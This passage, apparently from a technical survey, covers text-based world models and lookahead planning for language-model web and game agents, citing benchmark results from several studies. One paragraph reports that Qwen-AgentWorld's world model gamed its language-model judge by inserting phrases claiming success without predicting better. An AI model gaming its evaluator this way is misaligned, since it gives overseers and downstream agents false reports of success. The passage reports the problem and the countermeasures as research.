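The real scorers mostly fell short of this. When telling a correct query from a wrong one, CodeLlama-13B was right 49% to 58% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo about 76%. When Chen and colleagues ran each query and showed the scorer the result, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64–67% to 89–90%. These models are now far out of date, but the gain from running the queries is more likely to last than the accuracy figures.

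Re-ranking with the best scorer of this kind answered 70.3% of one set of database questions correctly, compared with 67.5% for tree search and 62.3% for the model's first answer. Tree search significantly outperformed re-ranking only when the scorer was perfect (76.2% against 71.0%).

Newer tests use scorers trained to judge each step of a solution. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search still did no better than choosing the best of several complete solutions, although it used much more computation. The scores became less reliable further into a solution.

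*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) compared a trained scorer with a model's own confidence on the maths benchmark MATH-500. With Llama-3.1-8B, Monte Carlo tree search solved 63.0% of the problems using the trained scorer and 61.4% using confidence alone. Beam search, a simpler method that keeps only a few partial solutions, solved 59.3% with the trained scorer and 57.0% with confidence, using about half as many tokens as Monte Carlo tree search. With the larger Qwen3-32B, beam search solved about 86% with either scorer.

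The scorer made a bigger difference in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026). Replacing a specialised scorer with Llama-3.1-8B's own judgement substantially lowered the accuracy of every search method.

The 90% threshold therefore depends on the number of candidates, the quality of the first choice and the method of comparison. In these tests, the scorer can read the written solutions directly, but an agent that scores imagined web pages also has to cope with errors in predicting those pages.

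### Conditions for looking ahead

Looking ahead is likely to pay under four conditions, and a developer can check each of them separately.

**The predictions are accurate where the policy goes.** *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that a model's total prediction error is a weak predictor of how well an agent will plan with it, and that errors in the variables that matter for the decision are far more informative. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, but Rigorous Evaluations Are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that performance across 31 environments depended mainly on a few key steps and much less on task length.

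A direct test is to keep the planner and change the model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) does this in a simulated software project, where the score is the work shipped minus penalties for bugs and technical debt. A simple rule without a model scored 5.0. Three-step lookahead scored 7.5 with a model written as program code, the same as with the real environment. Two-step lookahead with a language model predicting each next state scored 0.0. Some of that failure may come from replies the program couldn't read, which it treated as predicting no change in the state.

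Another useful check is whether the scorer uses the predictions at all. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* tests this by shuffling the predictions between actions, reversing them, or replacing them with generic text of the same length. If the agent does just as well with the altered predictions, its gain must come from something else, such as the extra text or a second look at the options.

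**The scorer has to be reliable on imagined outcomes.** The test set should include the results of actions the policy rarely takes, because MuZero's value network seems to have failed on these. The scorer also has to be right more often than the policy's first choice on the same decisions. If the agent can make several attempts, looking ahead has to outperform re-ranking complete attempts.

**The first choice leaves room for improvement.** A developer can measure this by sampling several attempts and counting how often a later one succeeds when the first fails. Strong models may leave little room. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 program-verification tasks in a plain loop with an exact proof checker, so the work on search focuses on smaller models.

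Looking ahead has more room to help in long tasks where an early mistake is hard to undo. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that explicit lookahead often let smaller language models outperform larger ones on such tasks. However, its environments were deterministic and provided explicit transitions and evaluation signals, so the first two conditions were largely met from the start.

Lookahead is more useful when real trials are slow, expensive or irreversible. An agent that can safely run a database query and look at the result has little reason to imagine it. Suppose lookahead takes 20 seconds and raises the share of correct choices from 70% to 90%. If a mistake wastes ten minutes, lookahead saves an average of two minutes of wasted time per decision. If the agent can undo the mistake in one minute, the saving is 12 seconds, less than the lookahead takes.

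## Building and testing a world model in text

A language-model agent receives text and issues commands as text, so its world model can also work in text. A text world model takes a page and a click and predicts the text of the next page. Developers usually start with an ordinary language model, which has already learned a lot about websites and software, and train it further on recorded interactions.

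*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from WebShop. The agent must find men's sleepwear with long sleeves and an elastic waistband, in the colour "multi 7" and size x-large, for under 80 dollars. It searches, opens a product page and clicks on x-large. The world model must then predict what the shop sends back.

### What counts as the state

In the excerpts from this episode, the list of sizes and colours is the same before and after the click on x-large. The choice appears only after the agent buys the product, when the confirmation page lists the size and colour. A model given only the current page couldn't predict those details.

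Dreamer would store the choice in its recurrent memory. Li and colleagues instead give their model the full history of pages and actions, from which it must retrieve the earlier click. People can read and edit this text history, and any language model can use it, whereas only networks trained on Dreamer's latent states can interpret those states. The drawback is that the history gets longer with every page.

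The format of the page also affects how much the model has to remember. WebShop's text is a flat list of labels. For real websites, many developers use the accessibility tree, an outline that browsers produce for screen readers. It lists each element's role (such as button or text box), name and properties, and leaves out layout code. A selected size could appear there as a property of its button, so the model could read it from the current page instead of remembering it.

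Some of the state never appears on a page. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (Deshpande, 2026) therefore gives the model the initial files and databases, the available tools, the rules of the environment, and instructions for the simulation, in addition to the conversation. The model writes only the next observation and has to track changes to the files and databases internally. For an online shop, the equivalent of these files and databases would be the product catalogue and stock levels, which outsiders rarely have.

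### The whole page or only the change

After the agent clicks x-large, the world model could predict the whole product page or only the change, "size x-large is now selected". *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of text world models, recommends predicting the whole observation when it is short and the rollout has to continue, and only the change when pages are long and a typical action alters few elements. Predicting only the change concentrates training on what the action did rather than on thousands of unchanged words.

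However, an agent can't click on a description of a change, so it needs a complete page with all the buttons to continue the rollout. One solution is to predict the change and then apply it to the old page. If the model passes on only descriptions, it loses information at each step. Li and colleagues' survey cites a test in which such descriptions worked about as well as full pages for short lookahead but got worse fastest as the lookahead grew.

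Dreamer can predict its complete latent state afresh at every step because that state is small. WebShop's pages, by contrast, average about 350 tokens (words or parts of words), so a language model with billions of parameters must generate about 1,750 tokens, usually one at a time, for a five-page rollout.

### Where the data come from

Like Dreamer 4, most text world models learn from a fixed set of recordings. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o act in four environments and kept both its successes and failures. Other developers record random clicks on live websites, or have a language model invent both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. Invented data costs the least, but it can only reflect the language model's existing predictions about the environment.

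More varied environments require more training data and benefit from larger models. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 episodes in text games with fixed rules. In WebShop it kept improving up to about 70,000, and for a large collection of online tools it was still rising at 160,000 examples. A model with 1.5 billion parameters captured most of the games' rules, while larger models did better on WebShop and the tools.

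Training on several environments at once can reduce the data needed for each. With only 1,000 episodes per environment, a model trained on several environments generally beat models trained on one environment each, especially in WebShop and one of the games, except in the tool collection, where the separate model did better.

### Accuracy on the next observation

*From Word to World* tests Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in five environments and scores them by exact match. Given the real history so far, the model must reproduce the next observation word for word and correctly predict whether the task is complete. The table compares the fine-tuned Qwen model with the best of seven general models, which saw only three examples in their prompts.

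| Environment | Task | Training data | Best general model | Fine-tuned Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household chores | 40,000 episodes | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | Simple science experiments | 40,000 episodes | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Text adventures | 40,000 episodes | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | Shopping | 70,000 episodes | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Single calls to online tools | 160,000 calls | 0.0% | 48.9% |

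The fine-tuned Llama model scored within two percentage points of Qwen in every case. The general models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so the gap between the general and fine-tuned models may be smaller now.

Li and colleagues obtained the near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld after giving the world model a description of the full starting state, including things the agent can't see. In one ALFWorld kitchen, for example, the description says that cabinet 3 is closed and contains a mug, so the model doesn't have to guess what the agent will find there. The model had no such description in the other three environments.

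StableToolBench shows the opposite case. In one example, the agent asks a tool for the SWIFT codes of banks in Japan. The real tool returns a long list of actual banks, while the model returns a correctly formatted list of four made-up ones, with codes such as 01234567. The model has learned the format of an answer but has no access to the database behind it. Across the test set, its word overlap with the real answers is 79%, much higher than its exact-match score, but correct formatting raises overlap even when the facts are wrong.

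### Replaying imagined actions in reality

Exact match tests one step at a time, with a correct history. In a rollout the model also has to cope with its own earlier mistakes. To test this, Li and colleagues let an agent attempt a task inside the world model, then carried out the same actions in the real environment. The agent couldn't adjust its actions during the replay. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts in the real environment directly. These are the averages for seven agents with the Qwen world model:

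| Environment | Success in reality | Success inside the model | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

With the Llama world model, the ratio was 0.98 in ALFWorld and 0.76 in WebShop.

The middle columns show two kinds of failure. In TextWorld, the model was too easy for some agents. GPT-4o-mini completed every task inside it, but only 69% of its replays succeeded. In WebShop, agents did worse inside the model than in the real shop. GPT-4o succeeded 29.4% of the time in the real shop, 17.4% in the model and 16.5% on replay. Most of its successes in the model seem to have worked on replay too, but it had fewer of them than in the real shop, probably because the right product was often missing from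 the imagined search results.

The model can't predict which of WebShop's many products a search will return. When Li and colleagues started the rollout from real search results, GPT-4o's consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Dreamer's branched rollouts use the same idea. This result suggests having a shopping agent run the real search and imagine only the clicks that follow.

The world model was trained on GPT-4o's behaviour and was less reliable for agents that behaved differently, such as the weaker GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's ratio in WebShop was 0.16, but the success rates behind it were about 1% and 6%, so a few tasks could change it a lot. In SciWorld, Li and colleagues compared a model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o episodes with one trained on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four, but its ratio rose from 0.49 with the first model to 0.81 with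 the second.

Broader data did not help every agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though it supplied a quarter of the mixed data. Average success on replay across the eight agents tested was about the same with either model (36.9% and 36.2%). With a fixed amount of data, variety seems to have raised accuracy for some agents and lowered it for others. An agent in training starts out weak and makes unusual mistakes, so it probably needs the broader data more than a finished agent does.

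### Why 79% accuracy doesn't mean 31% success

Suppose a WebShop task takes five steps and the model predicts each page correctly 79% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of five correct pages would be 0.79⁵ ≈ 0.31. The consistency ratio was 0.67, however, which suggests that more than 31% of imagined episodes are usable.

The main problem is that exact match counts harmless differences as errors. In one TextWorld episode, the agent examines a door. The game returns "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the model predicts a description of the door as looking well-built, but the agent unlocks it either way. By the same calculation, an eight-step TextWorld task would have a 6% chance of matching throughout (0.706⁸), yet the ratio there was 0.92.

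Errors also aren't independent. A model with 79% accuracy per page could predict 79% of episodes without an error if it got every page right in those episodes and every page wrong in the rest. In WebShop, the errors are probably concentrated on search results, whereas after a click on a size the model may only have to copy the previous page.

An agent can recover from some errors, for example by searching again, but others ruin the whole episode. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a TextWorld rollout in which the agent had the lettuce it needed and was standing next to the stove where it had to put it. The agent walked south into the living room, and the world model then wrote that there was no way back north. The agent wandered between rooms until it reached the 50-step limit.

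The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability either, and it doesn't require the same tasks to succeed in reality and on replay. If an agent solves tasks 1 to 10 in reality and tasks 11 to 20 on replay, its ratio is 1. Huang and colleagues therefore use a stricter version, the pairwise consistency ratio, which is the share of tasks solved in reality that also succeed on replay and would be 0 in this example. For Qwen3-8B, a small agent tested in WebShop, the ordinary ratio was 0.83 and the pairwise ratio was 0.34.

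Ratios from different papers are hard to compare because they also depend on the test procedure. Huang and colleagues retested the same WebShop world model and obtained an ordinary ratio of 0.92 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.56 in the original tests. They removed the randomness from the agents' choices, which may explain part of the difference.

### Rewarding the right decision

A predicted page can match nearly all of the real one and still leave out the detail the agent needs. Suppose a page of search results contains one suitable product. If the model omits that product, the agent will click on something else. Omitting several unsuitable products makes the predicted page less like the real one, but the agent will still make the right choice.

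Huang and colleagues tested this by deleting either the target or irrelevant content from recorded observations. They then compared the edited versions with the originals, with higher scores meaning a better match:

| Measure | Irrelevant content missing | Target missing |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Similarity of meaning (BERTScore) | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o's rating | 0.47 | 0.82 |
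| Whether an agent chooses the same action | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| BehR | 0.76 | 0.10 |

The version without the target does better on the first three measures, because deleting one item changes less text. (GPT-4o gave its rating without seeing the agent's next action.) DreamerV2 may have had a similar problem with the one-pixel ball in Video Pinball.

The last measure, the Behaviour Consistency Reward or BehR, also serves as a training signal. It works like this:

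1. Take a recorded page and the action that an expert agent chose next.
2. Have the world model generate five versions of that page from the history before it.
3. Have a second language model, the reference agent, calculate the probability of the recorded action after the real page and after each generated page.
4. Score each generated page by how close the two probabilities are.
5. Make the world model more likely to generate the pages that scored above the average of the five.

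The score in step 4 is

R = −|ℓ_pred − ℓ_real|

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token of the recorded action. Suppose ℓ is −0.2 after the real page, −3.0 after a page without the target, and −0.3 after a page without some irrelevant products. The scores are then −2.8 and −0.1. The formula also penalises a page that makes the right action too obvious, for example by listing only the suitable product. Otherwise the world model could become an easier version of the real shop.

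Like MuZero's training, BehR favours what matters for decisions. But it needs only recordings and a language model whose probabilities the developer can read, not values or search results.

Huang and colleagues started from the Qwen world model in *From Word to World* and trained it further with BehR. This table shows how many of the tasks that each agent solved in the real WebShop also succeeded on replay:

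| Agent | Tasks solved in reality (of 200) | Pairwise ratio before BehR | Pairwise ratio after BehR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29 | 0.345 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33 | 0.455 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 38 | 0.760 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 0.730 | 0.740 |

These gains are small, at about four, one, three and one tasks, and each model comes from a single training run. But the pairwise ratio rose fairly consistently across both environments, two base models and four agents, increasing in 13 of 16 comparisons and staying the same in three. Using the same training method to reward word overlap instead lowered the ratio for both Qwen agents in the table.

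The largest gain also depends on the choice of reference agent. Qwen3-8B, the reference in these runs, improved the most. With Ministral-3-8B as the reference, Qwen3-8B's gain disappeared, while GPT-5's ratio rose to 0.782.

The clearest benefit was for weak agents in TextWorld. The small Qwen3-0.6B solved none of the 200 tasks in the real game but appeared to solve 85 of them in the original world model. After BehR training, this number fell to 19. A policy trained on these false successes would learn to repeat them, so removing them probably matters more than a few extra replayed purchases.

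BehR evaluates a page only one action ahead. After the agent clicks on x-large, the next action is to choose a colour, and a page can support that choice even if the model fails to preserve the size in later pages. The reward also covers only the recorded action, so it doesn't test whether the page would correctly guide an agent through a different one.

### WebWorld

The models discussed so far each cover a shop or a game. In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to simulate websites in general. About half of the 1.06 million training items are chats, questions and answers, and descriptions, although they describe the set as more than a million real web interactions. Of the rest, about 294,000 are short episodes of random clicking and form-filling on live sites, 38,000 come from language-model agents that explored sites with their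 own goals, and 94,000 come from agents carrying out assigned tasks. After this training, 1,000 examples of written reasoning were enough to teach the model to explain a change before predicting the page.

To test the models, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o compare predicted pages with real ones and score whether the action had the correct effect. WebWorld-32B averaged 71.0 out of 100 across nine kinds of test, about the same as Claude Opus 4.1's 71.3. Qwen3-32B, which is the same size but lacks the web training, scored 40.1. The test pages came from the same collection process as the training data, which favours WebWorld. The scores also depend on GPT-4o noticing small omissions, which it failed to do in Huang and colleagues' deletion test, although the instructions there were different.

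Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the simulator is useful for training. They generated 8,000 successful episodes inside WebWorld and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them. Qwen3-8B's success rate on WebArena, a set of tasks on sandbox copies of websites, rose from 9.8% to 20.7%. A 14-billion-parameter agent improved from 15.1% to 24.3%, close to GPT-4o's 26.6%. These gains are relative to agents without this training, so they don't show how imagined episodes compare with the same number of real ones.

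Using WebWorld for lookahead produced a smaller gain. On MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks, an agent that always took its first choice succeeded 64.3% of the time. Simulating three candidate actions with WebWorld raised this to 65.5% with GPT-4o as the scorer and 67.5% with GPT-5. The standard error is about 1.9 points, so even the larger gain could be partly due to chance. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model is more valuable for producing training data than for lookahead.

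They also report that WebWorld is too optimistic, tending to predict that an action achieves what the agent wanted. Their data selection may contribute to this. They removed steps after which the page did not change, because these often came from slow connections, and kept only successful episodes of the set tasks. The training data therefore contains few clicks that do nothing. Dreamer 4's video prediction, by contrast, was trained on failures as well as successes.

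### Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, extends the approach to seven kinds of environment: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The larger of its two models has 397 billion parameters. The team collected more than 10 million interaction episodes and trained the models in three stages.

Continued pretraining teaches the model how environments respond. Besides the episodes, the data include texts on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, because simulating a hospital's records system requires some medical knowledge. Many responses just repeat the request, so the team trains on only a small fraction of these but keeps them in the history.

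**Fine-tuning** on 7,094 examples teaches the model to reason about what an action will do before it writes the result.

Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate predictions. Another language model compares each prediction with the real observation and rates the prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. For some examples, a program checks the answer instead.

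In the third stage, the world model learned to raise its judge's ratings without improving its predictions, a version of model exploitation. It did this by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The programmed checks helped to counter this, as did a rule that text with one correct answer must match exactly. If the behaviour had persisted, an agent training in the simulator would have received false reports of success.

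The team's benchmark, AgentWorldBench, has 2,170 test cases from real sessions in which strong agents worked on existing benchmarks. It avoids some of the problems with exact match by treating different kinds of content differently. The contents of a file that the agent has just written must be right, while the version number of preinstalled software only has to be plausible, and a timestamp only needs a valid format and range. GPT-5.2 does the scoring, on a scale from 0 to 100:

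| Environment | Larger model before world-model training | After | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 68.3 | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| Web search | 30.8 | 37.8 | 37.3 |
| Terminal | 55.3 | 57.7 | 59.2 |
| Software projects | 64.4 | 68.5 | 66.3 |
| Websites | 48.6 | 51.0 | 54.7 |
| Desktop | 60.9 | 67.9 | 70.2 |
| Average, including Android | 54.7 | 58.7 | 58.3 |

The trained model has the best average by less than half a point and leads in only two of the seven environments. World-model training helped the smaller model more, raising its average from 47.7 to 56.4. However, the benchmark uses the same five criteria as the reward in the third stage, so part of the improvement may come from learning to score well on those criteria.

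Some of what the model learns carries over between environments. The team took a model without world-model training and ran the reinforcement-learning stage on terminal sessions alone. Its terminal score rose by 14.2 points. Its scores for software projects and web search also rose by more than 11 points each, and its tool-call score rose by 5.

Web search remained by far the hardest environment for every model. A model can often work out the result of a terminal command from the earlier commands, but search results depend on pages that it has never seen and that keep changing. Better training can make imagined search results more plausible, but the agent still needs to run a real search to get the actual results.

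## Simulating an action before taking it

Agents can use a text world model for decision-time lookahead. Researchers tried this early on, partly because it doesn't require retraining the agent's language model, and outsiders can't retrain many of the strongest ones.

### Propose, simulate, score

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, present a web agent called WebDreamer. In their example, the agent is on a shopping site and has three candidate actions: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. It makes the decision in four steps:

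1. A language model proposes candidate actions, and a second call removes those that are clearly irrelevant.
2. For each remaining candidate, the world model describes how the page would change. To look two steps ahead, a language model picks a next action on the imagined page, and the world model describes the result of that action too.
3. A language model judges whether each imagined sequence completes the task (1 point), is on track (0.5) or is wrong (0). The agent averages several of these verdicts.
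4. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the real page, and starts again.

In the example, "Electronics" wins with a score of 0.8. Three verdicts of "complete" and two of "on track" would give this average.

Suppose there are k candidates and the agent looks H steps ahead. Each imagined sequence takes H calls for predictions, H − 1 for imagined actions and one for scoring. With the two calls in step 1, a decision takes 2 + 2kH calls. With three candidates, that is 8 calls at a depth of one, 14 at a depth of two and 20 at a depth of three. A reactive agent, which acts without simulating, needs one. WebDreamer makes more calls than the formula gives because it simulates and scores each candidate several times.

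The number of predictions grows only linearly with depth because the agent imagines one continuation for each candidate. With three candidates and a depth of three, it makes 9 predictions, but it would need 39 (3 + 9 + 27) if it tried three actions on every imagined page.

### RAP: planning without a real environment

An earlier system, RAP, used one language model as both policy and world model. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) tested it on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a given order. The model proposes a move and predicts the resulting arrangement, and a Monte Carlo tree search like MuZero's selects which moves to explore further. RAP simulates the whole plan before giving its answer.

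They compared RAP with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes the plan one step after another without searching. These are the success rates with Llama-2 70B, by the number of moves in the shortest solution:

| Method | 2 moves | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 22% | 14% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| RAP, 10 rounds of search | 67% | 76% | 74% | 48% | 17% | 9% |

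More attempts alone don't explain the gain. With a smaller model, LLaMA-33B, at least one of ten chain-of-thought plans was correct on 7% of the four-move puzzles. RAP solved 86% of them with ten rounds of search and a single final plan.

Blocksworld is a favourable case, though, because the rules are fixed and RAP receives a list of the legal moves in each state. RAP can also count how many of the goal's conditions a predicted arrangement meets, so it doesn't depend on a language model to judge the outcome. A website provides neither the rules nor such a score.

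### What web agents gained

WebDreamer looked one step ahead in its main tests. The table shows its success rates with different world models. VisualWebArena uses sandbox copies of websites, while the other two benchmarks use live sites.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
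| WebDreamer with Qwen2-VL-7B | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search on real pages | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |

Dreamer-7B is Qwen2-VL-7B after training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions. Despite its name, it is only a world model and doesn't use the Dreamer procedure. The gain on Mind2Web-Live is about five tasks, so it could be partly due to chance.

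Tree search did slightly better than WebDreamer because it tries actions on the actual pages. To return to an earlier page, it resets the sandbox and repeats the actions that led there, which is impossible on a live site where the agent may already have placed an order. Tree search also took 750 to 970 seconds per task, compared with 180 to 230 for WebDreamer and 70 to 90 for the reactive agent.

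To check whether the simulation mattered, Gu and colleagues removed it and had the scorer judge the candidate actions directly. This version performed only slightly better than the reactive agent and well below the full WebDreamer.

In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) first tested whether language models could already predict the result of an action on a website. Four models had to choose the page that an action would lead to from two similar pages, and they were right only 55% of the time on average. In another test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct action from ten. It succeeded 53% of the time when it saw only the current page and 73% when it also saw the page that each action led to. Accurate predictions would therefore help models choose actions, but these models couldn't make them without training.

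One web agent uses a Llama-3.1-8B model, fine-tuned on about 14,000 recorded steps, to describe what an action would change on a page. The agent samples 20 actions from its policy, simulates the three most frequent, and has a second fine-tuned model estimate how far each result advances the task. On WebArena's 812 tasks, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%. In a similar setup, tree search on the real pages raised it from 15.0% to 19.2%, but took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for the simulating agent.

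On a sample of 200 tasks with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Chae and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Score the actions without simulating them | 18.0% |
| Simulate with an untrained GPT-4o-mini | 17.5% |
| Simulate with a model trained to predict whole pages | 14.5% |
| Simulate with a model trained to describe changes | 22.0% |

The agent completed about eight more tasks with the trained simulator, while the untrained one did not help at all. This fits WebDreamer's results, where Qwen2-VL-7B helped on only one of three benchmarks before training. But GPT-4o worked as a world model in WebDreamer without further training, so whether a model needs training probably depends on how strong it is.

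Even the trained simulator made many mistakes. In a sample of 50 wrong predictions, 42% included things that would not be on the page, such as products the shop didn't sell. Another 26% were wrong about how a website works, for example by including useful search results when the agent had typed a new query without deleting the old one.

### Why looking further ahead often hurts

WebDreamer did best at a simulation depth of one. Depths of two and three still outperformed the reactive agent, but by less. Gu and colleagues found that the main problem was the choice of imagined actions. On an imagined page, the language model tended to choose an action that would help with the task even if the predicted page had no button for it, which added to the world model's errors. After a few steps, every candidate seemed likely to succeed, so the scores no longer separated good first actions from bad ones.

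Chae and colleagues also found that errors accumulated when they simulated several steps, so they simulated the candidates at each step but took real steps in a sandbox to look deeper. With three candidates, the success rate rose from 17.1% at a depth of one to 19.6% at a depth of three. Using the same budget to simulate nine candidates at a depth of one gave 20.5%. The deeper search did worse than the wider one partly because elements on a page can get new identification numbers when it reloads, which makes the planned clicks fail.

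For these web agents, using extra computation to consider more candidate actions worked better than using it to simulate more steps ahead. RAP could search deeper because Blocksworld states are short and the rules never change.

### Choosing the depth at each step

Decisions differ in how much lookahead they need. Opening a drawer in ALFWorld's simulated household may need none, while deciding the order in which to collect two objects may need several steps. Before each action, the agent in *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses how many steps to imagine, which can be zero. It then imagines a single continuation of that length, checks it for progress or problems, and chooses its real action.

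The simpler version leaves the policy unchanged and has it pick the depth from the task and the current state. In the trained version, a small added network picks the depth. Expert recordings don't say how far an expert looked ahead, so Liu and colleagues construct the missing labels with this formula:

K = argmaxₖ [ln p(a* | s, τₖ) − λk]

Here a* is the expert's action in state s, τₖ is an imagined continuation of k steps, and λ is the penalty per imagined step. Suppose the log-probability of the expert's action is −1.2 without lookahead, −0.7 with one imagined step, −0.5 with two and −0.45 with three. With λ = 0.1, the scores are −1.2, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.75, so the label is two steps. The agent learns to predict these labels and copy the expert. It then trains by reinforcement learning in the real environment, with a small penalty for each imagined step.

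With Qwen3-8B as the policy, the success rates were:

| Agent | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive (ReAct) | 19.3% | 18.6% |
| RAP | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, policy unchanged | 41.4% | 25.3% |
| Behaviour cloning | 70.7% | 52.3% |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained | 88.6% | 68.1% |

The gain in the third row is large, but that agent used a world model trained on recordings of the same environment, which the reactive agent did not have.

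The result in the last row is harder to attribute to lookahead. Without the reinforcement-learning stage, the trained version scored 71.4% on ALFWorld, barely above behaviour cloning. The other trained agents in the main comparison learned by imitation, so they don't show how well the same reinforcement learning would work without imagined steps. The labels may also be part of the problem. The imagined continuations behind them follow the expert's recorded actions, so they may reveal the answer in a way the agent's own continuations can't.

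The evidence for adapting the depth is better. On ALFWorld, success with a fixed depth peaked at three steps and then fell as the predicted states became less accurate. Choosing the depth at each step gave a higher success rate with less computation. Adaptive depth also outperformed random depths, so the benefit came from matching the depth to the situation.

### Learning from experience without retraining

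A fixed world model will repeat its mistakes. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (Holt, Luyten and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with LWM-Planner, which extracts short facts from each finished episode. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice with holes in it, a fact might be the position of a hole. LWM-Planner keeps the facts that pass a test of consistency with good predictions and gives them to the language model, which uses them to propose actions, simulate each step and estimate the value of the result.

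On versions of FrozenLake, a small crafting game and ALFWorld, LWM-Planner collected more reward than reactive agents and agents that searched without its facts. But all three parts of its search use the same facts, so they can't correct one another if a fact is wrong. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, a 2025 preprint, acknowledges that poor facts can mislead the planner.

WorldEvolver, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, also leaves all weights unchanged. It works as follows:

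1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The system retrieves the five past steps whose actions share the most words with the draft. The world model uses their real results, along with a list of written rules, to predict what will happen.
3. If the prediction is confident enough, the agent sees it and can choose a different action. Otherwise the agent decides without it.
4. The agent acts, and the system stores the real result. If the prediction was wrong, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake, and later results raise or lower the rule's standing.

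With the open model Gemma-4-26B, the world model predicted 52.9% of next observations word for word in ALFWorld, up from 3.6%, and 51.6% in SciWorld, up from 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from retrieving past steps.

The effect on task success was much smaller. The table shows the share of tasks that a ReAct agent solved in at least one of five attempts, with the same language model as agent and world model:

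| Environment and model | No world model | Imagine-then-Plan | WorldEvolver, all predictions shown | WorldEvolver, confident predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 23.9% | 25.4% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 38.8% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| SciWorld, Gemma-4-26B | 44.4% | 34.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| SciWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 65.6% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

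The clearest gain from WorldEvolver is for Gemma in SciWorld, where it completes seven more of the 90 tasks. For the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, the confidence intervals with and without WorldEvolver overlap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a model can already work out many consequences of an action from its general knowledge and the history, so an explicit prediction adds little.

The version of Imagine-then-Plan that leaves the policy unchanged did worse than using no world model in three of these four cases. Liu and colleagues' world model had been fine-tuned on the environment, whereas here the same general model served as both agent and simulator, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Evidently, an agent can perform worse when it looks ahead with an unreliable model than when it doesn't look ahead at all.

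Withholding doubtful predictions helped in every row of the table. However, WorldEvolver measures confidence as the geometric mean of the predicted words' probabilities, which can be high even when the word that matters has a low probability. If the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to 99 words of a 100-word page, but only 0.30 to the word indicating whether a drawer is locked, the confidence score is still about 0.98.

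Imagine-then-Plan and WorldEvolver also simulate only one course of action before the agent reconsiders, instead of comparing several. In Chae and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o-mini on WebArena's map tasks, reconsidering one simulated action raised success from 11.6% to 13.4%, while comparing several candidates raised it to 22.3%.

### Checking a purchase before making it

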